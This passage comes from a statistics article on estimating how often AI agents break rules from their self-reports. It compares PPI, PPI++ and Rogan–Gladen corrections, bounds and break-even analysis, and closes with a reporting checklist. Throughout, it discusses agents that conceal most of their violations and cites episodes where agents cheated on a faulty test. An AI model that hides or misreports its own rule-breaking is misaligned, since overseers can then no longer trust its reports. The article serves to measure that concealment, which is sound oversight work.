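With λ = 0, this is a direct count that ignores the survey. With λ = 1, it is PPI. With λ = 1/J, it is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as an appendix to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows. PPI++, the tuned version mentioned earlier, picks the λ with the smallest variance. For a very large survey, that is

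λ = π(1 − π) × J / [p*(1 − p*)].

In the running example, the best weight is 0.65, whereas Rogan–Gladen uses 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1. Suppose the admission rate is two points higher in the survey than in the audit. Rogan–Gladen treats this as a real difference in behaviour and raises its estimate by 4.2 points. But if the audit is a random sample of the same work, the difference is due to chance, and the best weight raises the estimate by only 1.3 points.

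This is why PPI is more precise whenever both methods are valid. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with a random audit and large samples, plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no standard estimator can do better than PPI++ on yes-or-no data without further assumptions. The next table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 random checks and a very large survey, at a prevalence of 10% and a specificity of 98%:

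| Sensitivity | Direct count | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 68% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

At a sensitivity of 30%, which is typical of the better agents so far, even unlimited self-reports improve on the audit by at most about 0.2 points, so they are hardly worth collecting for this purpose, though they cost almost nothing.

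Chen and colleagues found the same ordering on real data. They took three sets of 414 to 494 human votes between Claude Opus 4 and another model, had two AI judges predict the votes, and used a random tenth of the votes as the audit. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But the ordinary formula, applied to the 40 to 50 audited votes alone, would have given intervals about 25 points wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their predictions to help.

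Ozer and colleagues' audit of their keyword search was a similar case. It included 60 reports from cheating episodes, but the search had flagged 30 of them, so the researchers could learn what it had missed only from the other 30. They could have estimated the share of such reports that mention the faulty test about as precisely by reading 60 at random, without any keyword search.

### What each method has to assume

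PPI makes no assumption about why agents misreport or whether their error rates are stable, but it needs an audit of a random sample of the work the survey describes. Cases found through complaints or suspicion won't do, because concealment affects which violations people find. Even with a random sample, if reviewers overlook well-hidden violations, PPI estimates the number reviewers would find rather than the true number.

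PPI can also be badly wrong when it relies on an old audit. Suppose the team applies the 8.5-point correction above to a new set of tasks where agents break the rules in only 2% of episodes but are just as candid as before. The agents report rule-breaking in 6.1% of episodes, so PPI gives an estimate of 14.6%. Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 2%, but it would also be wrong if candour had changed.

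A team that can audit a random sample of the episodes it wants to describe should do so, and use PPI++ to add the self-reports if they are informative enough to help. The Rogan–Gladen correction is for teams that can't audit, for instance because privacy rules keep them from reading users' logs, but have good error rates from elsewhere. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reaches much the same conclusion about comparisons between prompts. It allows a correction when direct rating is unavailable or too expensive and the calibration data are both representative and plentiful, and adds that PPI contributes nothing once a rater has labelled every case. For AI self-reports, a correction is suitable only in a narrow range of cases, because a team that can't audit the work also can't confirm that the old error rates still hold for it.

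### A floor without a ceiling

Without an audit or trustworthy error rates, a team can still work out which prevalences are compatible with the survey. Economists did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when tests were imperfect and most people had not taken one. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) combines data from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about test accuracy and about infection among untested people, and reports ranges instead of single figures. The method in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) lets the user set limits on the test's accuracy and on how strongly testing targets infected people.

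In the running example, agents admitted rule-breaking in 60 of 1,000 episodes, so p* is 6%. Write f for the false-admission rate, 1 − Sp. The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes

π = (p* − f) / (Se − f).

Suppose the team is confident only that f is at most 2%. The prevalence is lowest when false admissions account for as many of the 60 as possible and every agent that broke the rules admits it. That means f = 2% and Se = 100%, so

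π ≥ (0.06 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 4.1%.

The highest possible prevalence depends on the lowest sensitivity the team will consider. If f could be zero, the upper bound is p* divided by that sensitivity:

| Sensitivity is at least | Prevalence is at most |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 60% |
| no minimum | 100% |

In the last row, every agent breaks the rules and 6% of them admit it. Admissions therefore give a lower bound on the prevalence, which could be as high as 100% however many agents deny breaking the rules.

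The bounds above treat the 6% as exact. Using the lower end of its 95% interval, 4.5%, reduces the floor from 4.1% to 2.6%.

The floor is useful because it depends only on the false-admission rate, which a team can estimate from honest episodes, and these are easy to produce. If 150 agents work on tasks that offer no way to break the rule, and none admits to breaking it, the team can be 95% confident that the false-admission rate on such tasks is below 2%. The team still has to argue that agents are no more prone to false admissions in ordinary work, where instructions may be vaguer and an agent may confess to something that breaks no rule.

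If the team can read some of the survey's logs, it can avoid that argument by checking the 60 admissions. If 42 are true, agents broke the rules in at least 4.2% of the episodes, whatever the specificity was. To get an upper bound, the team also has to check denials. If it reads a random 200 of the 940 and finds 9 violations, it can estimate that there are about 42 among all the denials. The estimated prevalence is then 8.4%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 12%. This takes 260 checks and has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 260 episodes chosen without looking at the answers. Self-reports can help an audit even at a sensitivity of 50%, because checking the admissions finds about half of the violations.

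Bounds also help when a team has audited only suspicious episodes. Suppose it reads 100 such episodes out of a total of 1,000 and finds 40 violations. Without further assumptions, the prevalence is between 4% and 94%. If the team can justify assuming that violations are no more common in the other 900 episodes, the upper bound falls to 40%. The range is still wide, but a reader who doubts the assumption can see how much it narrowed the range.

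### How candid would the agents have to be?

A break-even analysis runs the calculation in the other direction. The team picks a prevalence that would matter and works out the sensitivity that would produce it. Solving the equation for p* gives

Se = [p* − f × (1 − π)] / π.

For 2% false admissions and a prevalence of 10%, this is (0.06 − 0.018)/0.10 = 0.42. For a prevalence of 50%, it is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.50 = 0.10. Other false-admission rates give other values:

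| True prevalence | Se needed if f is 0% | Se needed if f is 2% | Se needed if f is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | impossible | 82% | 44% |
| 10% | 60% | 42% | 24% |
| 20% | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 12% | 10% | 8% |

The survey's 60 admissions thus mean that agents break the rules in more than 10% of episodes if they admit less than 42% of their violations, assuming 2% false admissions. Seventeen of the eighteen strict sensitivities in the earlier table are below 42%, so the true rate would be above 10% if the surveyed agents were like those seventeen. This comparison isn't conclusive, because agents may admit more when asked directly than those agents volunteered.

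An interval from a guessed prior tends to hide this reasoning. Suppose two analysts both assume 2% false admissions. One thinks any sensitivity from 30% to 80% is equally likely, and the other uses a range of 10% to 60% instead. Leaving out sampling error, the first gets a 95% interval from 5% to 14% and the second from 7% to 43%. Both use the same survey and method, but someone who sees only the intervals can't tell what the analysts disagree about. The break-even table is the same for both, and it reduces their dispute to the factual question of whether these agents admit more or less than 42% of their violations.

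Answering that question may also take few validated cases. Suppose a developer would delay a release if agents broke the rules in more than 10% of episodes. It only needs good evidence of whether sensitivity is above or below 42%. If agents admit 5 violations in 25 validated cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 7% to 41%, just below that threshold. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 points took more than 90 cases in the earlier calculation. The 25 cases do need to resemble the ones in the survey. The developer should also repeat the calculation with a different false-admission rate, since at 4% the break-even sensitivity drops to 24%, which is inside the interval, and these cases would no longer answer the question.

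The same approach works for the reference labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* counts how many of 600 labels would have to change to erase each difference it measured between two prompts. The counts for three comparisons were 7, 21 and 50. Its two AI raters disagreed on 4.75% of all labels, or about 28 in 600. Disagreements don't normally all push a result in the same direction, so comparing the counts with 28 is a severe test, but it shows that the first difference has very little support and the third has a good deal.

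A full probabilistic bias analysis is still worthwhile when the team has evidence for its priors, because bounds give extreme cases as much prominence as likely ones. If the priors would only be guesses, it is more honest to report the floor and the break-even table, which readers with better information can use directly.

### What to report

The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers AI judges, but most of it applies to self-reports. It asks researchers to state whether a figure is raw or corrected, to describe the calibration data, and to make a weaker claim when the diagnostics look bad instead of switching to whichever estimator gives the most favourable result. A survey of AI agents that corrects its results should report:

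- the exact question, the point in the conversation where the agent received it, and the rules for scoring vague answers and silence
- the model version, reasoning setting, mix of tasks and dates
- the number of episodes and admissions before any correction
- the source of the validation data, including whether they are a random sample of the survey's own episodes, how many violations and honest episodes they contain, and who or what decided which was which
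- sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, separately for each model if the survey compares models
- the prior for each error rate, the reason for choosing it, and whether the analysis drew the two rates together or independently
- the share of impossible draws and what the analysis did with them
- the results under at least one rival prior that a critic might hold, along with the floor and the break-even sensitivities
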